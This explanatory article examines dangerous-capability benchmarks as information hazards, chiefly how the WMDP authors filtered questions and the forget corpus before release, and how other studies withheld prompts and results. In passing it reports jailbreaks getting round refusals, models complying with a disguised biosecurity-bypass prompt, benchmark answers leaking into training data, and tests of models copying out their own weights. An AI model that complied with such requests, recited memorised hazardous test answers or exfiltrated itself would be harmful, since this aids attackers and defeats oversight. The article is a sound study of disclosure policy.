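# Dangerous-capability benchmarks as information hazards and the filtered release of WMDP

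## How a test of dangerous knowledge can spread that knowledge

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that measures whether an AI model has knowledge or skills useful for causing serious harm, such as making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into computer systems. Many of these benchmarks are exams with an answer key, scored by the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. AI companies, government institutions and academic researchers use them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations when they make decisions about releasing a model.

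A test of hazardous knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They reasoned that a dataset of truly sensitive information would make malicious actors more capable, so they asked about closely related knowledge instead. Judging that choice requires knowing what a test can reveal and to whom, and what researchers lose when outsiders can't see it.

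### Information hazards and attention hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or general, like the fact that an atomic bomb is possible, which was useful to anyone thinking of building one.

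Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when pointing to a known fact or method draws people to it, even if no new detail is added. He explained that an attacker must search through countless ways of doing harm, most of them ineffective, so anyone who singles out the potent ones does part of the attacker's work. The fact that information is already public is therefore not a complete defence of publishing it again.

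Two historical cases make it plausible that attention can start a weapons programme. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri told a compatriot that al-Qaeda noticed biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that they were simple to produce. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Geneva protocols' public repudiation of biological weapons persuaded Japan that Western powers thought them useful. Both cases concern a whole class of weapon, and they leave open how much a list of exam topics would add for someone who has already started. However, one biosecurity expert in *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks that thrilling stories about garage-built plagues attract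 dangerous people, while a sober account of the expense and obstacles would put them off.

### What each part of a benchmark gives away

A question reveals information even without its answer. Its wording presupposes certain facts, and a multiple-choice question also lists the right answer among its options, so a reader who had no idea where to look now has four candidates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which reflects discussions among large AI developers, advises evaluators who publish a sample question to black out hazardous details such as the name of the virus.

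The answer key then shows which candidate is right. Much of what it confirms may already be published, but the literature also contains errors and dead ends that an untrained attacker will struggle to recognise. Exam writers have already separated the correct information from the rest. At least two experts from different organisations checked each WMDP question, which makes the test a better measurement but also makes its answers more reliable for an attacker.

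The attention hazard comes mostly from the list of topics. Benchmark authors can include only a limited number of questions and write them about what worries them, so the number of questions per topic roughly ranks expert fears. Li and colleagues judged that an open benchmark could not list every dual-use area of biology (one useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes), and they kept to areas whose disclosure they thought unlikely to add significant risk. Similarly, Bakerlee and Alexanian are willing to say publicly that some makers of synthetic DNA do not screen their orders adequately, but they consider a list naming those companies an information hazard.

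The texts that experts use to write a benchmark's questions can also spread dangerous knowledge, because a list of them shows a reader what to study. This risk is easy to overlook because the texts are not part of the test. WMDP is also used for research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. An unlearning method needs a forget corpus, a collection of texts that shows it which knowledge to remove. Li and colleagues included in their biology forget corpus the papers from which the experts had written the questions. Anyone who obtains such a corpus gets the relevant literature already separated from the irrelevant.

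Finally, a published table that ranks models by their knowledge of hazardous topics also shows readers which model to ask. The Frontier Model Forum therefore warns against drawing undue attention to models that are good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards, though it would name a model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help to fix the problem. A score is an imperfect guide for an attacker, since a model may know the separate facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into a working plan. The methods used to obtain a score can matter more than the score itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, notes that techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

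### The vault technicians' exam

A set of questions can reveal sensitive information even when each question is harmless. Suppose a trade association writes a 100-question exam to certify technicians who service bank vaults. The questions cover matters such as how often to oil a hinge or what to enter in the logbook after a cold night. Every answer is in manuals that the manufacturers hand out freely, and a burglar would gain nothing from any single question. But 40 of the questions concern the same small bracket on the same model of door. Although no question describes how to open a vault or mentions that the bracket is weak, a burglar who reads the whole exam learns that the trade is worried about that bracket.

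Suppose a door has 200 parts and exactly one is weak. A burglar who studies the parts in random order will check about 100 on average before finding it. If an exam about the door focuses on five parts, including the weak one, a burglar who studies only those will find it after three on average, even though nobody has revealed which part is weak.

The association could ask a committee to remove alarming questions, but a committee that reads one question at a time would find none to remove, because each of the forty is harmless on its own. Cutting ten at random would leave thirty that give the same signal. Cutting all forty would remove the signal, but also the part of the exam that the association cared about most. Printing the exam with forty blacked-out lines under the heading "Brackets" would be even worse because, as Bostrom observed, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something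 may infer that it is valuable.

How much a piece of dangerous information helps someone also depends on what else they lack. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown, and the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous. If the project also takes tools and years of practice that the person lacks, the information alone helps little.

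### Leakage into training data

A test posted on the web can also end up in the training data of language models, because developers train them on enormous quantities of web text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens: a crawler copies the benchmark's files, blog posts and worked solutions repeat the questions, someone builds a fine-tuning dataset out of similar items, or a developer deliberately includes the test to raise a score. A check that finds no contamination may not stay valid, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a later crawl can pick up a benchmark that was absent from earlier ones.

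*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much of various tests four public base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) could reproduce. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in a well-known programming test, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in another test, OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the programming problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it fell from first place among the four to last.

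None of those 20 was a dangerous-capability benchmark, so the experiment does not establish that any model recites WMDP, but it does show that a model can memorize a public test with its answer key and reproduce both. If the test were hazardous, that would itself be a leak, and the authors could not undo it by taking their file down.

Leaked answers raise a model's score, which makes the developer look better on an ordinary benchmark but makes the model look more dangerous on a dangerous-capability benchmark. A model that has memorised the answers to hazardous questions does know those facts. But testers can no longer infer from its score how much it knows of the much larger body of hazardous knowledge around those questions, which was the purpose of the test.

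Keeping a test private prevents only the first of five ways, listed in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), that an AI model can get answers without reasoning them out. The training data may contain the test items, the documents behind them, later news that settles a question, or many similar questions, and a model with web access may look up answers during the test. Biology tests are clearly vulnerable to the second, because experts write questions from published papers that a model may have seen. Having seen those papers inflates the score if the test is supposed to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but not if it is supposed to measure knowledge, since a model that learned a fact from the original paper does know it.

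### What secrecy costs

If only a developer's own staff can see a test, nobody else can find its mistakes. The questions may be badly worded, the answer key may be wrong, or the whole test may assume an unrealistic attack. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, consider public transparency about what the tests measure and how they inform decisions crucial for trust in AI development. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that a wider pool of reviewers could do a great deal of good because the science is young and companies sometimes test in a hurry. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours suspects that biosecurity's confidential threat models contain severe errors. The expert says that the people who guard such information make too many errors in the work that can be checked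 to justify the trust they ask for. This is a single anonymous opinion about biosecurity in general, and secrecy makes it hard to confirm or refute.

Private tests also make it hard to compare models. If one company reports 60% on its own exam and a rival reports 40% on another, nobody can tell which model knows more. *FUSE* (2026), which presents a new evaluation framework, describes the closest existing work as specific to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported as separate measurements that do not form a single profile. *FUSE* is promoting its own alternative, but the problem it describes matters for policy because proposals for governing advanced AI assume that comparable third-party measurements exist.

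Li and colleagues released WMDP because, they argued, the lack of a public benchmark was holding up defensive research on unlearning hazardous knowledge, since researchers who invent a method need an agreed way to show that the knowledge is gone. Researchers still use WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new unlearning method with its questions and corpora. In an essay on information hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue that secrecy also makes a field hard for newcomers to enter, and that dangerous work is harder to stop when nobody may discuss why it is dangerous.

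### Why openness against secrecy is the wrong axis

Openness and secrecy both have drawbacks, but Lewis and colleagues argue that the choice is more complicated than a single tradeoff between them. Most biological information is dual-use to some degree and accumulates in small steps from earlier open work, so it can't be neatly sorted into safe and hazardous. The hazard also depends on who might misuse the information. They argue that easily discovered facts can be shared widely when the threat is a few highly sophisticated attackers, who know them already or soon will. Sharing the same facts is risky when the threat is a large number of unsophisticated attackers, many of whom would never have discovered them alone. Secrecy can also increase danger as well as reduce it. For example, scientists withheld the sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin, which kept other laboratories from checking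 the claim.

Lewis and colleagues recommend considering the hazard before doing the work, and asking how much the result would help well-meaning people and how much it would help malicious ones. They then recommend disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages malicious people relative to well-meaning ones. Under this rule, a release that helps attackers a little can be right if it helps defenders a great deal, but there is no case for a release that helps both equally. Researchers can also choose how to disclose, for example by verifying who receives the information or by publishing a finding without advertising how someone might misuse it. Technical jargon gives some protection too, although Lewis and colleagues concede that this may not last as science becomes more accessible.

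Under the rule, the parts of a benchmark need not be released together. A researcher comparing two unlearning methods needs the questions and answer key, but not the detailed attack scenarios behind them, which may be what an attacker wants most. The rule's weakness is that it requires a comparison nobody has a good way to measure, so people who agree on the principle can still disagree about every release. Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, which makes information that clarifies the hazard very valuable. A benchmark is meant to supply such information, so their advice supports both releasing it and withholding it.

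In practice, there are three ways to respond to this risk. The first, used for WMDP, is to publish a filtered substitute. It consists of proxy questions, which ask about knowledge that is close to, leads to or forms part of the hazardous knowledge, and it leaves out the items that experts judged sensitive. The second is to keep the test private, so that only the developer or a few trusted evaluators can see it. The third is to disclose more than was disclosed for WMDP, on the view that the benefits of outside scrutiny and better defences outweigh the little an attacker would learn.

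## How the WMDP authors filtered their benchmark for release

Li and colleagues criticized the dangerous-capability tests of early 2024 because developers kept them private and each test covered only a few ways of doing harm. Some tests checked whether a model could build a biological weapon from start to finish, and others checked whether it could hack well enough to copy its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) out of the developer's computers. A model might fail both kinds of test and still help with an attack that nobody had thought to test for.

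A developer could answer the second complaint by writing a much broader test and keeping it private, so the case for publication rests mainly on unlearning. AI companies rely chiefly on training models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get round refusals with specially crafted prompts, known as jailbreaks. Companies can also remove hazardous texts before training, but an attacker who can train the model further may put the knowledge back. Li and colleagues proposed that a company that keeps its weights to itself should use unlearning to remove the knowledge just before it offers the model to customers, so that jailbreaking the model wouldn't expose that knowledge. Outside researchers could work on unlearning methods, but they needed a shared test to compare them. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI and one of the WMDP authors, complained more broadly to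 TIME that there had been no benchmark for discussing how dangerous one model was compared with another.

WMDP uses multiple-choice questions with four options because a computer can score them, so researchers can repeat the test after every change to a method. Guessing gives a score of about 25%, so an unlearning method should lower a model's WMDP score to about that level without changing its scores on general tests.

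### The questions and the people who wrote them

The current version of WMDP has 3,668 questions: 1,273 in WMDP-Bio, 1,987 in WMDP-Cyber and 408 in WMDP-Chem. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale AI and a consortium of over twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners. The biosecurity authors include researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and SecureBio. The project cost over $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. TIME reports that the two lead organisations paid the experts $200,000.

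Much of that time went into finding questions that would test for dangerous knowledge and still be safe to publish. Anjali Gopal, a SecureBio researcher and co-author, described an attention hazard to TIME, saying that careless disclosure in biosecurity can make the problem worse by directing people straight to the most serious threats.

### Asking about knowledge close to the danger

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels, coloured like a traffic light. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell with energy. Red is knowledge that would directly help someone make a weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Yellow is specialist knowledge that is much closer to weapon-making than school textbook material is, but falls short of instructions. WMDP's questions test yellow knowledge. Li and colleagues hoped to use the results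 to estimate how much red knowledge a model has, and to remove the red by removing the yellow.

A yellow question has to be related to something red to measure anything of interest, so Li and colleagues looked for knowledge that was a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazardous knowledge. Suppose a bakery wants to test whether a rival's cook could copy its secret cake, without printing the recipe in the exam. It could ask how to temper chocolate, which the cook must learn before attempting the cake (a precursor), how to make a similar cake whose recipe has been in cookbooks for years (a neighbour), or how to make the glaze (a component). A cook who can answer none of these almost certainly can't make the cake, but one who answers them all might still fail, because the exam doesn't test whether she can put the parts together. Similarly, Li and colleagues treat a low WMDP score as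 better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

In the WMDP authors' examples, the questions relate to hazardous knowledge differently in each field. In biology, one line of published research comes before the development of new viruses, so they expect a model that forgets that research to lose much of its knowledge of how to develop the viruses. In chemistry, a single topic can contain both harmless and very sensitive questions, and they wrote questions near the boundary. A cyberweapon has several parts, some of which also have ordinary uses, so they asked about the parts that are mainly offensive.

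That preference for offensive knowledge applies to the whole benchmark. If WMDP included many questions about laboratory safety, for example, researchers who used it to develop unlearning methods would be rewarded for making models forget laboratory safety. Leaving such questions out makes the benchmark a better target for unlearning, but it probably also makes the list of topics more informative to an attacker, since defensive questions would partly obscure what the experts fear.

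### Threat models with deliberate gaps

Before writing questions, the experts drew up threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and where an AI model might help. The biology threat model runs from planning through design, construction and testing to the release of a pathogen. For the planning stage, Li and colleagues included publicly available information about past biological weapons and attacks, along with some current research areas that they consider dual-use. For construction, they say they mainly included knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find through routine online sources.

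Some of the historical questions touch on how attackers released pathogens, but the WMDP authors deliberately added nothing further about the final step, releasing potential pandemic pathogens, because they considered that information too sensitive. They also consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas of biology to cover.

These early decisions did more to limit the attention hazard than deleting individual questions could. In the vault exam example, the remedy would be to rule out the bracket as a topic before anyone writes the forty questions. The WMDP paper does disclose that the benchmark leaves material out, which tells readers that the authors consider release sensitive, but that would surprise few people.

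The cybersecurity model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and writing a program to exploit it, launching the attack, and keeping access afterwards. The WMDP paper emphasizes the second stage. It is often the hardest and can take skilled people years, but once someone packages the result as a tool, much less skilled people can use it. The chemistry model covers every step from obtaining materials to using a weapon, including avoiding detection.

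Some biosecurity experts object that attackers are held back by a lack of materials and equipment rather than a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those barriers, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. If they are right, there is more reason both to test models for such knowledge and to be careful about what a test gives away.

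### Flagging, cross-checking and legal review

The authors then asked experts in each field to flag any question that seemed to contain sensitive information, and immediately excluded the flagged questions. In discussions, the experts' concerns were mostly about biology and chemistry, so the authors added a second step, called cross-checking, for those two fields but not for cybersecurity. In this step, two more experts judged whether each question was sensitive.

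| Part | Published questions | Expert review for sensitive content | Number withheld as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | Flagging, then two cross-checkers | 122 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987 | Flagging | Not reported |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 | Flagging, then two cross-checkers | Not reported |

More than half of the published questions had only the first round of sensitivity review, because they are about cybersecurity. At least two experts checked every question in the benchmark for quality, but they could confirm that a question was clear and its answer correct without considering whether it should be published.

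Finally, outside lawyers helped the authors assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, particularly the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ITAR covers military items, while the EAR covers a wider range of goods and technology, much of it dual-use. Both can apply to technical information as well as physical goods. The legal review was narrower than the experts' review because export law determines whether someone may lawfully share technical information with foreigners, and a list of topics can be lawful to share but still show an attacker what to research.

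The paper gives the order of the steps but few of the details an outsider would need to judge how strict they were. The experts flagged questions according to their own risk models, and the authors published no common criteria. They also don't report how often the experts disagreed, or how many questions they removed from the chemistry and cybersecurity parts. They had a good reason to withhold precise criteria for what counts as sensitive, because readers could use them to find the sensitive material. A rate of disagreement seems less likely to help an attacker.

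The paper also does not explain what happened when the two cross-checkers disagreed. Depending on the rule, the same two reviewers could produce either a very cautious benchmark or a fairly permissive one. Suppose each of them recognises a truly sensitive question 80% of the time, independently of the other. If one objection is enough to remove a question, the pair will miss only 4% of the sensitive ones (0.2 × 0.2). If both must object, they will miss 36%, because they both catch only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). But removing questions on a single objection also discards more harmless ones. If each expert wrongly objects to 10% of the harmless questions, that rule discards 19% of them, against 1% if both must agree. These rates are invented, and real experts in the same field probably share some blind spots, which would make a second opinion less valuable than the calculation suggests.

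### The withheld set

During this process the authors identified 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and removed them from WMDP-Bio. They published 1,273 biology questions, so they removed at most about 9% of those they wrote. This low rate alone doesn't show whether the filter was lenient. The experts were already trying to write yellow questions, so it might mean that they usually succeeded, or that the reviewers rarely objected.

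The authors kept the 122 questions as a private test, and later used them to check whether scores on the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous material. Keeping them also means that a file exists containing the biology questions the experts thought most sensitive. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter article about the project, explains that the unlearning method doesn't need access to the hazardous information itself, and that collecting such information would be risky because someone could leak or steal it. The withheld set is a small collection of that kind, although a question with four options reveals far less than a set of instructions.

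Li and colleagues concede that what they published might still help attackers. In a standard questionnaire at the end of the paper, which asks how the research could increase catastrophic risk, they write that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use" by lowering the barrier to causing a catastrophe. They offer the filtering process as the remedy, but filtering individual questions does little to prevent a roadmap, which depends mainly on the topics they chose.

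### Why the benchmark shrank

The authors released WMDP with 4,157 questions in March 2024, but by April it had 3,668. The Center for AI Safety's original announcement still gives the older figure, so someone who compares the two could easily conclude that the authors withdrew 489 questions as too dangerous.

The WMDP authors removed questions that had formatting problems or were too long, along with biology questions that were not hazardous enough to belong in the benchmark. The two versions of the paper support this explanation, since both report a withheld set of exactly 122 questions. That number would presumably have risen if the authors had moved hundreds of sensitive questions out of public view. Removing the mild biology questions made the remaining test slightly more concentrated on hazardous knowledge.

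The revision also replaced the unlearning method, CUT, with RMU. Scores reported for "the WMDP method" in March 2024 are therefore for CUT, not for RMU, which researchers now use as a comparison.

### Access to the forget corpus

RMU alters a model's internal activity on hazardous text and is designed to preserve that activity on ordinary text. It lowers scores on WMDP without much loss of general ability, although models also lose some knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The authors assembled one forget corpus for biology and one for cybersecurity. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. According to TIME, they also considered dangerous chemical knowledge less harmful and harder to separate from ordinary chemistry.

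For the cybersecurity corpus, the researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much technical detail it gave about offensive methods. They kept passages that scored 9 or higher. The biology corpus consists of papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research.

Restricting access to the corpus protects only the selection of papers, because anyone can find the papers themselves in PubMed. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of removing hazardous texts before training, describes the corpus as about 20,000 scientific papers labelled as containing biorisk material. PubMed lists tens of millions of papers, so the corpus narrows the field more than a thousandfold. This helps an attacker less than the figure suggests, because a few search terms also narrow the field, and 20,000 papers are still far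 too many to read. However, an attacker could give the whole collection to a language model, as training data or as a library to search.

The corpus is also a poor substitute for an answer key. *SHRED* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, checked whether any of the longer words in each correct WMDP answer appeared in the corpus. At least one did for 92.9% of the biology questions, but in many of these matches the corpus used the word without containing the relevant fact. *SHRED* concluded that a substantial fraction of WMDP's questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget corpora.

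Researchers who wanted the biology corpus could request it through SecureBio's online form. Applicants provide their name, email address and institutional affiliations, the names and affiliations of all collaborators who may have access, and, for academics, the name of the principal investigator. They also agree not to share the corpus with anyone else without explicit permission. According to the form, applicants who haven't received the data within 24 hours should send an email.

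This is a modest barrier. It creates a record of who has the corpus and probably puts off people who are merely curious or don't want to give a name. But a day leaves little time to verify an applicant's identity, and someone without an institution can enter "N/A". Li and colleagues recommend stricter checks for people who want to use a model that still has its hazardous knowledge, with the developer verifying both their identity and their intentions. A lighter check for the corpus is defensible if its contents are public and only the selection is sensitive. Once an approved researcher has a copy, Li and colleagues can rely only on that person's promise not to spread it.

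The Center for AI Safety has since listed the corpus alongside the questions in its *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The listing shows about 24,500 entries and a last update in May 2025. The files may still be restricted, because Hugging Face lets owners require people to apply for access to a publicly listed dataset. In May 2026 *SHRED* still described the forget corpus as "release-controlled".

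## The case for keeping hazardous tests private and the case for disclosing more

Li and colleagues could publish WMDP because its questions leave out the most dangerous knowledge, but this omission also makes a model's answers only indirect evidence of whether it could help with an attack. Supporters of private tests want more direct tests that only a few trusted people can see. Supporters of disclosure reply that outsiders then have to take those people's reports on trust.

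### Better tests are more dangerous to publish

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) lists principles for testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It recommends tasks that correspond to successive steps on a path to causing harm, so that testers can estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. It also recommends minimizing information hazards. These aims conflict, because a set of tasks that follows the path closely also outlines it.

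The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work in virology, including practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. SecureBio intended the questions to have no answers online. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider the VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than WMDP. But if someone posted a question with its answer, an attacker would gain information they could not have found with a search engine before, and the question would stop working as a test.

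There is some historical evidence that attackers read what scientists publish. According to RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications, and the group built a rudimentary laboratory with no other guidance. The planned attack never happened, so the case is good evidence that open literature can prompt and guide a programme, but much weaker evidence that it is enough to complete one.

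### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes in detail who should see which information about safety evaluations. It covers benchmarks, adversarial testing and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it.

| Tier | Who sees the information | What falls in the tier |
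|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, the general method, the background of any participants, the models tested, harmless sample tasks, the main findings and limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and techniques for making a model perform better in the test |
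| 3 | Those who must act on it, such as the model's developer or a national security agency | Ways to exploit a specific model, details of training data that improves biology scores, and private test questions |

Under these rules, the 122 questions that Li and colleagues withheld belong in Tier 3, and the biology forget corpus fits roughly in Tier 2. What belongs in each tier can change with the results. For example, the Forum would normally publish a main finding, but not one that confirms a new biological threat. If the threat is very large, it would also keep full threat models mostly private, even within trusted networks.

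The Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard. This is stricter than the rule Lewis and colleagues propose, which allows a release that helps attackers a little if it helps defenders much more. The Forum, an association of companies, also restricts some material partly because it is proprietary, so a reader who finds a detail missing can't tell whether the company withheld it to protect the public or a trade secret.

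The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most clearly about whether developers should publish techniques for improving a model's performance. Many favored publication, because a low score means little if the testers hardly tried to raise it. Others worried that attackers would copy the techniques. Without a consensus, the Forum put them in Tier 2 and suggested that developers could still publish a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent.

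For specific vulnerabilities, the proposal resembles the usual practice in cybersecurity, where researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it after a repair or a deadline. The Forum would allow wider sharing once a developer has fixed the model, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works for flaws in a model's safeguards because a repair makes the details less useful to attackers. It works less well for biological knowledge, since no one can patch a pathogen, and it fails for a model with public weights, since the developer can't recall the copies.

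### Dividing a test into public and restricted parts

A benchmark can be published in part. When Liu and colleagues released ABC-Bench in June 2026, they published the design of its three tasks, the scoring criteria, and the scores of eight models and a group of human experts. They withheld the prompt for one task, which involves getting past a biosecurity safeguard. They had worded that prompt to hide its malicious purpose. Several recent models refused it on every attempt, but others complied, so publishing it would have given readers a request that some models accept.

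Liu and colleagues defend publication partly on the ground that the tasks test capabilities already documented in public literature. But they also say that no published protocol exists for the task whose prompt they omitted, and that this is why models did worst on it. Omitting the prompt is therefore sensible, but their defence doesn't cover the task that most needs one. They still describe what the task asks for, so some attention hazard remains. They judge that the benefits are greater, noting that major AI companies already use the benchmark to test models before release.

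*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) withheld more of its benchmark. The benchmark, also from SecureBio, measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests rather than what it knows. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts: 249 on topics with catastrophic potential, 149 on dual-use research that verified scientists might be allowed to ask about, and 144 safe prompts that a model should always answer. The public can see the list of themes, a few sample prompts and the scores of 52 models. Organisations with a track record in AI safety research can request the data, and the researchers hold back a further set of prompts to detect whether a developer has trained a model on the test.

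A refusal test can be scored without an answer key, which limits what a leak would reveal. Marshall and colleagues count a response as a failure if it contains the substance that the user requested, whether or not it is accurate, so a thief would get the experts' questions without confirmed answers.

The results are also sensitive, because they can show which dangerous prompts models will answer. A single theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered instead of refusing, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Marshall and colleagues reported this gap but withheld the theme's name. They did name all 52 models and ranked them by the share of prompts they refused, from 5.6% to 96.4%. The ranking probably adds little danger, because anyone can find a permissive model by trying a few, and publicity puts pressure on that model's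 developer.

### What readers of company reports must take on trust

Ho and Berg examined the biological-risk evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had carried out any. For the other four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta), Ho and Berg could clearly interpret the results on publicly described benchmarks, but on most other tests they could do little more than take the companies' word.

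Their main example is a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which no one could reach unless the scale goes above 100%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of the scale or the scoring rubric.

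A detailed rubric might well help an attacker, and Ho and Berg accept that some such secrecy is justified. But it's hard to see how anyone could misuse the maximum score. Companies also left out how hard they had tried to draw out a model's abilities and whether their adversarial testers were experts. Ho and Berg conclude that information hazards are unlikely to be "the full story". They note that companies may have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a dangerous capability brings extra safety requirements.

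Anthropic was nevertheless the most thorough of the eight companies. It reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. None of the other companies gave clear risk thresholds for individual tests. Ho and Berg could criticise Anthropic's threshold only because Anthropic had published one. Companies can avoid this sort of criticism by disclosing nothing, which discourages disclosure.

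*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* shows how a detail that poses no hazard can change a conclusion. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of VCT in which the model picks one correct option. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires finding every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader could not have known that the choice might hide an improvement.

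The same paper examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in spring 2025 and found that none included a sample question from its chemical and biological benchmarks. One of Anthropic's private tests had 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether they tested factual recall or planning. Information hazards are a weak excuse for this omission, because all three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose cautious guidelines still call for one sample question with the hazardous details removed. Publishing a single example also leaves a private test almost entirely secret.

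### Publishing results without the questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports alarming results from tests that were mostly private. The researchers gave problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each typically completed one long task, either with or without AI. People working without AI could still search the internet, while those working with AI could use several leading models from the first half of 2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

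Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy, but that number appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The table shows their results for VCT and another SecureBio test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT).

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
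| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts. Almost 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are an attention hazard, since they show that a model can stand in for years of training. They published because withholding the findings would hide a growing risk from the people who design regulations and access controls, and they left out any detail that could serve as instructions. This is a strong argument for publishing results, because an attacker can discover that chatbots help with biology by using one, but a government needs systematic evidence before it restricts anything. It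 is a much weaker argument for publishing the questions, and Zhang and colleagues did not publish those from the private tests.

The Frontier Model Forum would have disclosed less than Zhang and colleagues did, because it recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks. But readers need the methods to judge the findings. If Zhang and colleagues had published only the headline figure, readers could not have noticed the problem with the odds ratio or the experts' shorter time.

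The study also contains evidence for keeping tests private. Zhang and colleagues describe only two of its eight benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, as publicly released. A few participants found questions from both posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the hard part, which was finding the right literature. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result uncertain. But if the researchers are right, much of AI's help to novices lies in finding the right source, which strengthens the case for restricting the WMDP forget corpus.

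All of these tasks took place on a computer. Marshall and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in a real laboratory, which found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall benefit, although the models seemed to help with some steps. So few people in either group completed the whole procedure that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

### The botulinum toxin that few laboratories could check

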